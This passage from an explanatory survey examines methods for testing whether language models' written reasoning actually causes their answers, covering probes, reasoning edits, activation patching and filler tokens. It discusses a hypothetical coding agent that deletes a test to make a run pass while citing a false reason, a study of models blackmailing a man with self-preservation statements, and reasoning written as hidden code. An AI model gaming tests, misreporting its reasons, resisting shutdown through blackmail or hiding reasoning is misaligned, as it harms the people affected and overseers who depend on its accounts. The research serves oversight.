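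A probe may also be detecting the model's next word rather than its final answer. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, tested Qwen3.5-4B on puzzles with several candidate answers. They trained probes on the model's activations just before it first mentioned a wrong candidate. A probe for the candidate it was about to mention was right 96.6% of the time, while a probe for its final answer was right 22.1% of the time, close to chance. But in Qwen3-8B, tested on general-knowledge questions with a different kind of probe, the final answer was easier to decode than the upcoming candidate. Han and colleagues changed several things at once between these tests, so they can't say what made the difference.

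In *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, Mehta and Datta (2026) ran a Llama-3.1-70B agent ten times on each of 100 questions that required searching for documents. When the model's internal states at the fourth step were more similar across runs, the number of steps it took varied less (a correlation of −0.35). The association disappeared after Mehta and Datta controlled for how similar the retrieved text was. Runs that read the same documents tend to behave alike, whether or not the agent committed early. The internal states were also about as similar on questions the agent consistently got wrong as on those it got right, so this similarity can't show that an agent committed too soon.

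### When reasoning comes too late to matter

Timing is most informative when something in the prompt could have supplied the answer. *Self-Commitment Latency* (2026) measures how much reasoning a model needs before the answer it gives when forced to stop and answer matches its final one. Models given a hint often matched from the beginning, while models without one usually needed more reasoning. An early match can therefore suggest that the reasoning is a rationalisation, but a model may also settle early because the question is easy. Models may also commit to an answer before reasoning even without a hint. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) reports this in a model whose reasoning was often sound but had no effect on its answer.

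To show that reasoning came too late, a tester would ideally have four results for the same decision:

- The model gives its eventual answer when forced to answer before the reasoning, and at every later point.
- A probe finds that answer before the reasoning more reliably than a predictor that sees only the prompt.
- Changing the model's internal state at that early point, and nowhere else, changes the final answer.
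- Changing the content of the reasoning does not change the final answer.

None of these studies obtained all four. Even all four together would not rule out that the reasoning was a backup cause, which would have produced the same answer without the early commitment. To rule that out, the tester would have to block the early commitment and then change the reasoning again.

If the tester succeeds, the written reasoning did not cause the answer, but the belief it cites may have. In the same way, a flagged postcode can lead the loan agent both to refuse and to say why. A model's knowledge that Messi plays football could settle its answer at the colon and also lead it to write "Messi is a footballer" a moment later. Cox and colleagues found some support for this. When they translated their probe directions into words, they tended to get general concepts such as "impossible" rather than answer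 labels. The model may therefore have a belief about the case, as much as a decision, before it reasons.

### Asking why after the act

When a user asks the coding agent why it deleted a test, the agent can read the deletion in its history and infer a likely reason, as anyone with the same log could. Therefore, a reason that fits the deletion is weak evidence that the reason caused it.

Looking inside the model after it has written its reasoning doesn't solve the problem, because, as *Why2Speak* warns, activity recorded then may contain information copied from the written explanation. If the agent has just written that the test was out of date, a probe that finds the concept "out of date" may be detecting the effect of that sentence. A tester needs activity recorded before the agent wrote the sentence.

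If a tester relies on the agent's answers instead, those answers must not depend on the model having seen its own act. Atkinson and colleagues got such answers by asking about a model's preferences in separate conversations, where it couldn't read its choices. For a single decision, a tester can restore the prompt to its state just before the act and ask the agent what it is inclined to do and why, though the question may alter the decision.

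The tester can also falsify the record to show that the agent kept the test. If the agent defends keeping it as readily as it defended deleting it, its explanations probably come from reading the record. A simpler check is to give the true history to a different model. If that model offers the same reason, the user has learned nothing from the agent's answer that another reader couldn't have guessed from the log.

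## Testing a stated reason by changing it

If the coding agent writes that a test is out of date and then deletes it, a tester can go back to that sentence, change it to say that the test is current and let the agent carry on. The general method has four steps:

1. Run the model and keep its reasoning along with its answer or action.
2. Change one stated reason, leaving the question and all the earlier text as they were.
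3. Delete everything after the change and have the model continue from there.
4. Compare the new result with the original, over enough runs to allow for chance.

This method comes from *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023), in which one model rewrote a sentence of another model's reasoning to contain a mistake. In one question, 30% of a fictional people own a TV, and 24% of those own at least four. The model multiplied the two figures and correctly answered 7.2%. When the altered reasoning used 20% instead of 24%, the model calculated 6%, which wasn't among the options, and chose 4.67%. The changed figure clearly affected the answer, but the model didn't choose the option closest to its result, since 7.2% is slightly closer to 6% than 4.67% is.

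Lanham and colleagues also cut the reasoning short and made the model answer immediately. The reasoning changed the answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions, but more than 60% of the time on algebra problems. The two tests ranked the eight tasks in nearly the same order. A model can depend on its reasoning without gaining much accuracy from it. A set of logic questions ranked second for dependence, but reasoning raised accuracy on them by only one percentage point.

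On seven of the eight tasks, reasoning changed the answers of a model with 13 billion parameters more often than those of one with 175 billion, perhaps because the larger model could often answer without reasoning. Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, repeated this comparison with three families of open models. Some weak models gave the same answer with and without reasoning because they favoured a particular answer letter. After correction for this, the measure followed accuracy closely (an R² of 0.74, where 1 is a perfect fit). It may therefore depend more on which questions a model can easily answer than on whether its reasoning is faithful.

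### Easy questions and hard ones

A model can keep its answer in different ways after a tester changes its reasoning, so Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, looked at what the model wrote next. Suppose a girl has 5 apples and buys 3 more, and the tester changes the 3 in the model's reasoning to 7, giving a total of 12. There are three possible outcomes:

- Silent bypass: the model carries on as if nothing had changed and answers 8.
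- Self-correction: the model points out that the problem says 3, not 7, and answers 8.
- Error propagation: the model continues from 12 and gets the wrong answer.

The experiments mainly tested Gemma-2-9B, a small open model, on GSM8K (school maths problems), MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions) and BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning tasks). They included only questions that the model had answered correctly in at least three steps. Changing one step a quarter, half or three-quarters of the way through the reasoning produced 21,238 continuations.

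| Benchmark | Accuracy before any change | Silent bypass | Self-correction | Error propagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 86.5% | 94.5% | 1.6% | 3.9% |
| MMLU | 74.8% | 41.5% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 57.9% | 37.4% | 21.7% | 40.9% |

The harder the benchmark was for the model, the more often a planted error carried through to the answer. However, Jia and Mu had changed numbers and arithmetic operations in GSM8K and planted false statements in the other two, so the type of change could have explained the difference. To check this, they planted false statements in GSM8K reasoning and wrong numbers in the reasoning for multistep arithmetic, one of the BIG-Bench Hard tasks. The rates of error propagation were:

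| Type of change | GSM8K | Multistep arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical | 3.9% | 64.5% |
| False statement | 6.5% | 18.6% |

They then fitted a statistical model to 28,584 continuations. Difficulty accounted for 98.8% of the variation that it explained, and the type of change for 0.8%. The type of change can matter more than that small share suggests. In multistep arithmetic, a numerical change misled the language model more than three times as often as a false statement did.

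The best evidence that difficulty matters comes from within MMLU, where every question had four options and received the same types of change. Error propagation was 7.5% in high-school psychology, where Gemma answered 93% of the original questions correctly, and 52.2% in college mathematics, where it answered 36% correctly.

The content of the false statement also matters for a causal relevance requirement. Some statements asserted a wrong answer with great confidence, while others contradicted a factual premise. On MMLU, the first kind misled the model 31.0% of the time and the second kind 8.5% of the time. The lower figure is more relevant because justifications mostly cite premises.

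The labels also need some caution. Suppose the planted text says that "not true" evaluates to true, and the model then uses the correct value without comment. It is hard to tell whether the model corrected the error or ignored it. Jia and Mu had another model, Claude Haiku, judge such cases using four versions of its instructions. Among the 15,336 continuations without error propagation, the share labelled as silent bypass ranged from 4.0% to 89.2% across the four versions. The rate of error propagation stayed the same because it depends on whether the final answer is wrong.

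Two people also labelled 500 of the continuations. They always agreed with each other on whether an error had propagated, and they matched the published label in 96% of cases. Across all three labels, the match fell to 76%, mostly because they chose silent bypass where the published label was self-correction. They found that the automatic scoring had marked some correct BIG-Bench Hard answers as wrong. In a small random sample, they put error propagation at 24% on BIG-Bench Hard (the published labels gave 44%), 15% on MMLU and 0% on GSM8K. The gradient across benchmarks seems real but is probably less steep than the published rates suggest.

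Llama-3.1-8B followed planted errors 12.4% of the time on GSM8K, 62.8% on MMLU and 65.5% on BIG-Bench Hard. A small DeepSeek model trained to reason at length did so much less often (5.1%, 2.7% and 16.8%, respectively). None of these models has more than about 9 billion parameters, so the rates may not carry over to much larger ones.

### Scoring every step

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, measured the influence of each step in a model's reasoning. They slightly changed the numbers in a step, made the model answer immediately and recorded how probable it considered the answer that it had reached with its full reasoning. They did this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps changed as well. Their True Thinking Score (TTS) for a step s is:

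TTS(s) = ½ × (|necessity| + |sufficiency|)

- Necessity is the probability of the original answer with the step intact, minus its probability with the step changed, when the earlier steps are intact.
- Sufficiency is the same difference when the earlier steps have been changed.

Suppose changing a step lowers the probability from 0.90 to 0.88 when the earlier steps are intact, and from 0.50 to 0.10 when they aren't. The score is ½ × (0.02 + 0.40) = 0.21. A test that changed only this step would show almost no effect, because the earlier steps were enough to produce the answer. The sufficiency term therefore partly corrects for backup causes.

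Zhao and colleagues treat a step as decorative if it scores 0.005 or less. On MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, nearly 60% of steps in Qwen3.6-35B were decorative, compared with about 35% in Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% in Nemotron3-Super-120B. Influence was also very uneven. In a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model working on harder competition problems, steps scored about 0.03 on average, and only 6.4% scored above 0.3. In some decorative steps, a model appeared to check its own work. After the researchers corrupted the earlier reasoning, a model might write out a correct check and still give the wrong answer that the corrupted steps implied.

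Researchers tested the score by deleting steps and asking the model to answer from the rest. In Nemotron3-Super-120B, removing the lowest-scoring half of the steps largely preserved accuracy, while removing high-scoring steps quickly reduced it. Low scores therefore identify text that a model can do without.

Still, a low score doesn't prove that a step was decorative. The model has to answer straight after the step, so a step that affects the answer through later reasoning may appear to do nothing. "Let's try the cosine rule" hardly changes the answer a model would give at that moment, but it may determine the rest of the reasoning. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their method can miss causal paths and is aimed mainly at mathematics. Changing a number is also a poor way to test a reason such as "the test is out of date".

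### When the model repairs the change

*Project Ariadne* (Khanzadeh, 2026) audited an agent based on GPT-4o by reversing the logic of its first reasoning step and letting it continue. An audit counted as a violation if the agent still gave nearly the same answer. The violation rate was 92% for general knowledge, 96% for science and 20% for mathematics. In one audit, the altered first step denied that people cause global warming, and the agent's answer hardly changed.

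The paper doesn't make clear how many cases these rates are based on. Its set-up gives 500 queries, but its results give 30 audited traces. The overall violation rate of 76.7% matches 23 violations in 30 traces. But a rate that rounds to 92% needs a group of at least 12, and one that rounds to 96% needs at least 23, so the separate rates can't all come from the same 30 traces.

The inference also has a problem when the model undoes the change. An intervention is supposed to set a variable to a new value and keep it there, and otherwise the tester never finds out what the model would have done with a different belief. Khanzadeh reports that the agent often noticed the contradiction in a later step and returned to its original answer, and treats this as good for accuracy but "catastrophic" for faithfulness. But the original answer may still have depended on the step that was altered. If someone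 alters a figure in an accountant's notes and she restores it after checking the invoice, her total stays the same even though the figure determined it.

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) likewise counts silent error correction as a violation of causal relevance. This is more reasonable when the model made the error itself than when a tester planted it. If a model writes that 5 + 3 = 9 and then silently uses 8, the 9 played no part in its answer, so its written steps don't lead to that answer. But a planted error was never the model's reason, and even if the model silently ignores it, the original step may have produced the original answer.

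Han, Lee and Do (2026), in *RFEval*, try to distinguish open repairs from silent ones. For each of 7,186 problems, they wrote a flawed argument for a wrong answer and inserted it at the start of the model's reasoning. They scored only cases where this argument supported a different answer from the model's own reasoning. A model counts as faithful on a problem if it meets two conditions:

- Stance consistency: the reasoning, any explanation and the final answer all support the same conclusion, or the model openly identifies what was wrong before it changes course. This must be true both with and without the inserted argument.
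- Causal influence: the inserted argument changes the conclusion of the model's new reasoning, its final answer or both.

Across 12 open models, 49.7% of the results were unfaithful. Most of these failures were inconsistencies that appeared after the insertion, such as a model accepting the flawed argument and then giving the correct answer without explanation. The 49.7% figure therefore doesn't measure how often the models' reasoning had no effect on their answers.

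The choice of measure can reverse the ranking of tasks. Mathematics had by far the lowest violation rate in *Project Ariadne*, but in *RFEval* only 28% of mathematics results were faithful, compared with 70% for legal decisions. Han and colleagues suggest that in mathematics a model has to fix a local error to finish the problem, which makes silent corrections more likely.

The definition doesn't fully solve the repair problem either. A model that openly rejects the flawed argument and returns to its original conclusion satisfies stance consistency but fails causal influence. It therefore still counts as unfaithful, and would score zero if it caught every planted flaw in this way.

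### Sentences the model would not have written

Sometimes a model doesn't treat planted text as its own reasoning. When Jia and Mu inserted confident false statements into Llama's GSM8K reasoning, 97.7% of the continuations were empty, apparently because the model treated the inserted statement as a final answer and stopped. Han and colleagues couldn't edit the reasoning of closed commercial models, so they supplied a flawed argument in conversation. The models often treated it as something the user had said.

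Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, compared planted sentences with ones the model produced itself. They tested whether sentences expressing something such as doubt or an ethical concern would deter models in scenarios where they threaten to expose private information, for example by blackmailing a man over an affair. Some planted sentences were handwritten, and others came from a different model or from the same model in another context. To get sentences that fitted the context, they had the model continue many times from the same point and picked continuations that expressed the meaning they wanted.

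The planted handwritten sentences had effects close to zero on average. The model's own sentences had much larger effects, and some kinds eliminated blackmail. In the blackmail scenario, the text that came next continued as if the sentence were not there in 24.5% of cases for handwritten sentences, compared with 11.4% for the model's own.

This is a good design because every continuation starts from identical text, so chance decides which sentence the model writes. But the model's sentence may also contain details that a generic handwritten one lacks, and those details could cause some of the measured effect. The method also can't be used if the model never writes the desired sentence, for example if the coding agent never writes that the test is current.

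Planted reasoning can have a large effect on what a system does. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (2026) tested a system that controls a robot from images and written instructions, and that writes out its reasoning before it moves. With a corrupted instruction, the robot succeeded in 11.5% of attempts. When the researchers kept the corrupted instruction but inserted the correct reasoning, which the system hadn't written, the robot succeeded in 59.3%.

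### Reasons that come back

A tester can avoid the repair problem by leaving the model no error to repair. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) describes a test that replaces the whole chain of thought with three dots and scores the original reasoning as unfaithful if the answer stays the same. But a model that can reach the answer in another way will fail this test even if it relied on that reasoning the first time. The but-for test has the same problem when the loan agent had several sufficient reasons to refuse an applicant.

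A deleted reason may also reappear a few sentences later. Macar and colleagues deal with this by removing a sentence, letting the model continue, and removing the same idea again each time it comes back. They define a sentence's resilience as the number of removals needed. They then compare the model's decisions in runs where the idea never returned with those in runs that kept the original sentence.

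They applied this to four reasoning models in the blackmail scenario. When they didn't account for removed ideas coming back, all types of sentence seemed about equally important. When they did, sentences that set out a plan stood out as more important, such as one proposing an email to make clear that the man's affair would come to light. Statements of self-preservation, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", stopped coming back after one to four removals and had almost no effect on the decision.

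This is fairly strong evidence that those statements didn't contribute to the blackmail. It is weaker evidence that self-preservation played no part, because removing every mention of a motive from the text doesn't remove the motive from the model, and the prompt that might have produced it was still there.

### Swapping the legal authority

A tester can tell the model to consider something different instead of editing its reasoning. The model then has no altered sentence to detect or reject. Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026), in *Cited but Not Consulted*, tested seven open models of 8 to 70 billion parameters this way. They told the models to decide legal questions and name the authority they relied on, then swapped the authority while keeping the facts the same. For example, they asked whether a case involved a violation of Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects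 private life, then asked the same about Article 3, which prohibits torture.

The models named the right authority in 66.7% to 100% of cases, as expected given their instructions, but their verdicts changed much less reliably. The swap changed between 30.0% and 76.7% of verdicts on the European cases and on a task about the subject matter of US Supreme Court opinions. On confidentiality agreements, where the authority was a contractual obligation, it changed between 43.3% and 50.0% of verdicts.

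These figures don't directly measure rates of faithfulness, because sometimes the verdict should stay the same. If the facts show neither a violation of privacy nor torture, a model that carefully applied each article would correctly answer "no violation" both times. But if prison staff read a detainee's medical letters without consent, the right answer may well be "violation" under Article 8 and "no violation" under Article 3. Only cases like this, where the correct verdicts differ, give a clean test, because a model that applied the law correctly would change its verdict every time.

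Sadhu and colleagues reran the comparison on such cases. The share of verdicts that changed was:

| Model | European human rights cases | US Supreme Court opinions | Confidentiality agreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 48.1% | 33.3% | 66.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 51.9% | 36.7% | 66.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.3% | 51.7% | 50.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 21.4% | 46.7% | 63.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 43.3% | 66.7% | 66.7% |
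| Legal-Δ-14B | not tested | not tested | 66.7% |

These rates are far below 100%, so naming an authority is poor evidence that the verdict depended on it. But the samples are small, with about 30 cases in each of the first two columns and only 10 to 12 in the last. An unchanged verdict must also be wrong under one of the two authorities, and the model may have made that error by misapplying an article rather than ignoring it. Llama-3-8B had the lowest rate on the European cases, and it had answered only 48% of them correctly in the original sample.

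Not every change in verdict came from the authority. In the original European sample, rewording the question without altering its meaning changed 14% to 23% of verdicts. For the two Qwen models, a made-up authority with no legal standing changed more verdicts (43% and 52%) than the real alternative did (33% and 31%).

Another drawback of swapping one article for another is that it changes the question as well as the authority. The fourth task avoided this. The models had to choose which of five legal holdings a court decision had cited, and the researchers replaced only the name of the cited case, with "Doe v. Roe". This changed 0.0% to 21.7% of the answers. The result shows that the name was often unnecessary, but not that the models ignored the law it stood for, since a competent lawyer could probably also pick the right holding from the surrounding text without knowing the name.

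### What a changed answer shows

If an agent's answer changes after a tester edits its stated reason, the new text probably made a difference, provided that a plain rerun or a harmless rewording changes the answer much less often. The original reason may still have made no difference. Suppose a coding agent deletes a test and gives the reason "this test is out of date". A tester replaces this with "the user asked me to keep this test", and the agent keeps it. The edit added a new reason to keep the test, so the result doesn't show whether the old reason led to the deletion. If the tester instead writes only that the test is current, and the agent then keeps it, the stated reason probably did affect the decision to delete it.

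An unchanged answer is harder to interpret. The stated reason may have had no effect on the answer, but the agent may also have reread the file and restored its original belief, dismissed the planted sentence, or had another sufficient reason to delete the test. Reading the continuation will reveal a correction only if the agent writes it out. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) therefore compares text edits with changes to the model's internal activity on the same items.

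The tester can also change the file itself to show that the test is current, so that the agent finds no contrary evidence when it rereads the file. The other likely motive for deleting the test is to help the run succeed, and the tester can remove that motive by making the test pass. The tester then runs the agent many times with an out-of-date test and many times with a current one. If the agent deletes the out-of-date test much more often, its belief that the test is out of date can lead to a deletion without the other motive. If it deletes both about equally often, that belief probably didn't influence the original deletion, even though the agent gave it as the reason.

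## Whether the content of a reason affects the action

A soprano singing a plea for mercy can shatter a glass with a high note. The glass breaks because of the pitch and loudness of the sound, and it would break even if the words meant nothing. The philosopher Fred Dretske used this example in a 1988 passage that *Dretske and the causality of reasons* quotes. He held that a reason explains what someone does only if its meaning affects what they do.

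A test that only removes a stated reason can miss this distinction. If the soprano had kept silent, the glass would have survived, so her plea passes the but-for test. Likewise, if the coding agent acts differently after a tester deletes a sentence from its reasoning, the sentence had an effect, but its meaning may not have.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation* (2003) distinguishes the properties of a cause that matter to its effect from those that do not. When a square paperweight falls into soft clay, its shape explains the shape of the dent and its mass explains the depth, but its colour makes no difference. Ernest LePore and Barry Loewer proposed, roughly, that a property is relevant if the cause would not have had that effect without it. Critics reply that a mental property could pass this test merely because it depends on a physical property that actually produces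 the effect. They would remove only the mental property and hold the physical ones fixed, in which case the effect would remain. LePore and Loewer think this test is too strict, because a similar one would disqualify the physical properties too.

A language model processes words as numbers, and those numbers are always the physical cause of what it does, so no meaning could ever matter under a standard that requires the meaning itself to be the physical cause. A more useful standard is whether an agent's action changes with the meaning of its reason and stays the same when only the wording changes. A coding agent would pass if it deleted a software test after writing either "this test is out of date" or "this checks a feature that no longer exists", but kept it after writing "this test is up to date". A glass shattered by a sung plea would fail, because it would not break if the same plea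 were sung softly, but would break if a different word were sung on the same note.

### Reasoning text as working memory

Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, compare a model to someone in a room with a problem on a whiteboard. The person's memory resets every ten seconds, and between resets they can read the board, think and add one word. They would probably write down results but not how they reached them, and might use abbreviations or a private code that an observer would misread.

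A model generates text in a similar way. If S_k is all the text so far, M(S_k) is the token the model computes from it and ⊕ means "followed by", then:

S_{k+1} = S_k ⊕ M(S_k)

Only the text carries information from one cycle to the next. Models also cache earlier internal activity, but this only saves them from recomputing what the same text would produce. The text therefore serves as a state that holds what the process needs to continue, rather than a log of what it has done.

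Levy and colleagues illustrate the difference with the Catalan numbers, which begin 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. Each after the first is a sum of products of earlier ones, so 42 = 1×14 + 1×5 + 2×2 + 5×1 + 14×1. A program that writes down each number and reads the list back needs the first five to compute the sixth, but the list shows none of the multiplication. Another program could add 10 to every number before writing it and subtract 10 after reading it. It would work equally well, but its list would be 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52, and anyone who took these for the Catalan numbers would be wrong about every one.

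A causal relevance requirement doesn't oblige an agent to describe every computation, so the missing multiplication is not much of a problem for it. The private code is a more serious problem. Changing the 24 to 25 would change the program's final result, even though the number doesn't mean what it appears to mean. Similarly, the words "out of date" might function inside a coding agent as a code for "delete this so that the run succeeds". Editing those words could change the agent's action, but the user would still have the wrong idea of why it acted.

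Levy and colleagues leave open how likely such codes are. They cite experiments in which models trained to write irrelevant reasoning still gave accurate answers, so text can help without meaning what it seems to mean. But they also suggest that models might usually stick to ordinary meanings, because they learn from a vast amount of human writing in which conclusions follow from what the words mean, and because an unusual code might require extra computation. They also leave open whether one text can serve well as both working memory and an explanation.

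### Dots in place of reasons

Text might also help a model without carrying any information. Every extra token gives the model another position at which to compute, and later tokens can draw on the results. To test this, researchers replace the written reasoning before the answer with filler, such as a row of dots.

In early tests, filler tokens did not improve models' performance. Lanham found no benefit in Claude, and *LLMs are (mostly) not helped by filler tokens* found none in GPT-3, GPT-3.5 or Claude 2. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) also reported that filler did not help Claude 2 or GPT-3.5 on common benchmarks. If a model of that generation did better after reasoning in writing, the improvement probably came from the content of the reasoning.

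That inference is no longer safe. According to Redwood Research's *recent llms can use filler tokens*, filler such as "1 2 3" raised Claude Opus 4.5's score on fairly easy competition math problems from 45% to 51%. Repeating the problem many times had a similar effect. *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025) found gains in smaller open models too, though the best type and amount of filler varied by model.

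*Reading Between the Dots* (2026) studied two large open models on a task that involved recalling two facts and adding them. Adding 50 dots as filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 21.1% to 24.1%, and adding 50 counting tokens raised Kimi K2's from 27.3% to 35.6%. Filler placed before the question did not help, which makes sense if the models use the extra positions to work on the question. Transplanting cached internal activity at the filler positions from one example to another swapped the models' outputs, so this activity carried information that determined the answer, even though the dots themselves meant nothing.

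Models can also produce useful filler themselves. When told not to reason in words, the related model Kimi K2.5 wrote filler in 71% of attempts. In those attempts, its accuracy on systems of equations rose from 28.7% to 39.2% with 25 dots and to 45.8% with 25 counting tokens.

However, filler is not always neutral. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) tested Qwen3-235B on four-digit multiplication, where Fibonacci numbers improved accuracy by 1.5% but lists of animals, fruits or colours reduced it to almost zero. Some filler apparently changes the task the model performs as well as how much it can compute. A tester who replaces a reason with meaningless text should therefore try several kinds.

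Filler can serve as a control for the extra computation that written reasoning allows. Suppose a model scores 45% with no reasoning, 51% with filler and 80% with written reasoning. Extra computation could account for 6 of the 35 points gained, but the rest must depend on which words the model wrote. Filler did not match ordinary written reasoning in the Qwen experiments, so the words do seem to matter. But this control tests the text as a whole, not each reason in it. A coding agent could still write that a test is out of date while working out that deleting it will make the run succeed.

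### Changing a step without changing its words

A tester can check whether the content of a particular step matters by using activation patching, which replaces a network's internal values at one place with values from another run. If the answer merely gets worse, the patch may have damaged the computation regardless of what the step said. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* avoids this ambiguity because it uses patches that are each designed to produce a specific new answer.

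The task is to look up a chain of facts about invented names. For example, a prompt might state that Blim's guard is Dorv, Dorv's rival is Kesh and Tolm's rival is Wend. A model asked for the rival of Blim's guard writes "Dorv" as its first step and "Kesh" as its second, then answers "Kesh". The test of the first step works as follows:

1. Change one fact in the prompt, so that Blim's guard is Tolm. Run the model and record its internal activity at one layer where it states "Tolm" as the first step.
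2. Return to the original prompt and the original text, up to the end of the first step.
3. As the model processes "Dorv", replace its activity at that layer with the recording. The text itself still contains "Dorv".
4. Let the model continue. If it now answers "Wend", the step is load-bearing. If it still answers "Kesh", the patch had no effect, and any other answer counts as disruption.

A damaged computation would be unlikely to produce "Wend", because that answer requires the model's next lookup to use the information that the guard is Tolm.

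The researchers, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane, wrote 250 questions with two to six lookups, or hops. They kept only the runs in which the model followed the format and answered correctly, which left 224 for Qwen3-4B and 120 for the smaller Qwen3-1.7B. They also edited the text of the same steps, replacing "Dorv" with "Tolm" in plain view. For Qwen3-4B, the results were:

| Change | Share of cases with the predicted answer |
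|---|---|
| Patch the stated step, at layer 8 | 76.9% |
| Edit the text of the stated step | 88.2% |
| Patch the underlying fact in the prompt | 83% |
| Patch a random position instead | 11.3% |
| Patch the step after the model has answered | 0% |

In another control, the researchers patched in a name that came from a different question and did not appear in the current prompt. The model gave that name as its answer in only 1% to 15% of cases, so patching did not simply force a new name into the answer.

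The patches stopped working by layer 20 of the model's 36. By that depth, the information needed for the later text seems to have already passed to it from the step's earlier layers.

When the researchers matched the two tests case by case, 111 answers changed only under text editing and 14 changed only under patching. They conclude that text editing overstates how often the answer depends on a stated step. It may, because a model that had reached its answer some other way might still follow a new name in the text. But patching could also understate it, because a patch at layer 8 leaves traces of "Dorv" in the layers below, which can still affect later tokens. Even patching the underlying fact worked only 83% of the time, and the 17% of failures can hardly mean that the fact was irrelevant, since the model needs it to answer correctly. The true figure for stated steps may therefore lie between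 76.9% and 88.2%.

### Why longer problems gave a different pattern

The share of Qwen3-4B's stated steps that passed the patching test stayed between 75% and 79% as problems lengthened from two hops to six. For Qwen3-1.7B, it fell from 68.4% to 29.7%.

This looks like the opposite of Jia and Mu's result, in which errors planted by editing text affected more answers on harder benchmarks. The choice between patching and editing doesn't fully explain the difference. In Qwen3-4B, text editing changed more answers than patching did, by 20.2 points at two hops but only 6.6 at six. Since the patching rate hardly changed, text editing must also have changed fewer answers on the longer problems.

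One likely explanation is that difficulty means something different in each experiment. A model can often redo a school maths problem from the question, whatever its written reasoning contains, but this is harder with a difficult exam question. In the lookup task, extra hops lengthen the chain without requiring any new skill, so a small model has more places to lose track of an altered step.

The scoring also differs, because Jia and Mu counted any wrong final answer as a sign that the planted error had carried through, while the patching experiment counts only the predicted answer. If a small model follows the altered step and then makes an unrelated mistake, Jia and Mu's method would count the step as influential and the patching method would not. This difference would matter most on long problems, where small models make more mistakes.

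The smaller model's six-hop result may also reflect which questions were left to analyze. Qwen3-1.7B had usable runs on fewer than half of the questions, and the six-hop questions it answered correctly may not be typical. The experiment tested only two models from one family, so it can't establish that larger models in general rely more on their stated steps.

The invented names also make the experiment easier to run but less like a test of real reasons. In this task, "Tolm" means little beyond which name it is. Patching it in the lowest layers is almost the same as swapping one word for another, which is why the researchers based their main result on layer 8. A stronger experiment would use a reason such as "this test is out of date" and patch in the internal activity from a run that expressed the same idea in different words. If the agent still deleted the test, something closer to the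 meaning would be causing the deletion.

### Removing the concepts behind an answer

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, look for shared concepts rather than patching stated steps. They use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that describes a model's internal activity as a combination of a few active features chosen from a large set. Ideally, each feature corresponds to one concept. The test has four steps:

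1. Ask the model to answer a question directly, and record which features are active at the position where it answers.
2. Ask it to reason in writing first, and record the features at the same point.
3. Identify the features that are active both times.
4. Remove these shared features from the direct run and measure how much less probable the original answer becomes.

The measure is the drop in probability:

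Δp = P(answer with the shared features) − P(answer without them)

A large drop means that the model's direct answer depends on concepts that are also active after it reasons. Wang and colleagues tested five open models with up to 9 billion parameters on school maths, logic and science questions. They used only questions where the model gave the same answer with and without reasoning.

Removing the shared features had almost as large an effect as removing an equal number of the most active features. Removing the same number of other features, chosen at random, had almost no effect. The results were about the same whether the researchers removed the shared features from the direct run or from the run with written reasoning.

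However, the amount of overlap was a weak predictor of the size of the effect. A question with above-median overlap was only about 8% more likely than average to show an above-median drop. Finding the same concepts active in both runs is therefore poor evidence that they contributed to the answer. The effect also varied by layer, often peaking in the middle-to-late layers. In Llama-3.1-8B, the drop differed by as much as 0.3 between neighbouring layers, so a tester who examined only one layer could easily miss an important concept.

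A feature that contributes to an answer need not be a reason for it. Gemma-2-9B correctly answered a logic question about the decline of Chinese folk art by saying that folk culture needed protection. The features shared by its two runs included one for Chinese names in Latin letters and another for the style of exam questions. These may have helped the model process the question, but neither supports the answer. The model also left some causally important concepts out of its written reasoning, and some of what it wrote did not match its most active features.

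To apply this method to a justification, a tester would also have to show that the feature corresponds to the belief the agent cites. For example, a feature for "tests" would be active whether the agent believed a test was current or out of date.

### Adding 36 and 59

Researchers can sometimes trace a model's calculation closely enough to compare it with the model's own account. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One path through the network estimated the approximate size of the sum, while a parallel path calculated the last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. Together they gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the standard school method of adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1, then adding the tens.

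The description is a valid way to show that the answer is 95, but it is mostly wrong about what the model did. The model did combine the 6 and the 9 to find the last digit, but the carried 1 played no part in its computation. The discrepancy matters to anyone predicting where the model will make mistakes, because a rough estimate and a forgotten carry produce different kinds of error.

The model gave this explanation after answering. If it had written out the carrying first, it might well have used the written steps.

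### How much an internal check can establish

Tracing how a model adds two-digit numbers is much easier than tracing why an agent deleted a test. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) says that Anthropic's team spent years trying to understand neural networks fully by breaking them into interpretable parts. This has proved difficult, and the team has shifted towards work that could improve safety within 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, describes a similar change at Google DeepMind.

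Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. As models improve at this, testing only the written steps will cover less of what produces their actions, so the need for internal checks is growing.

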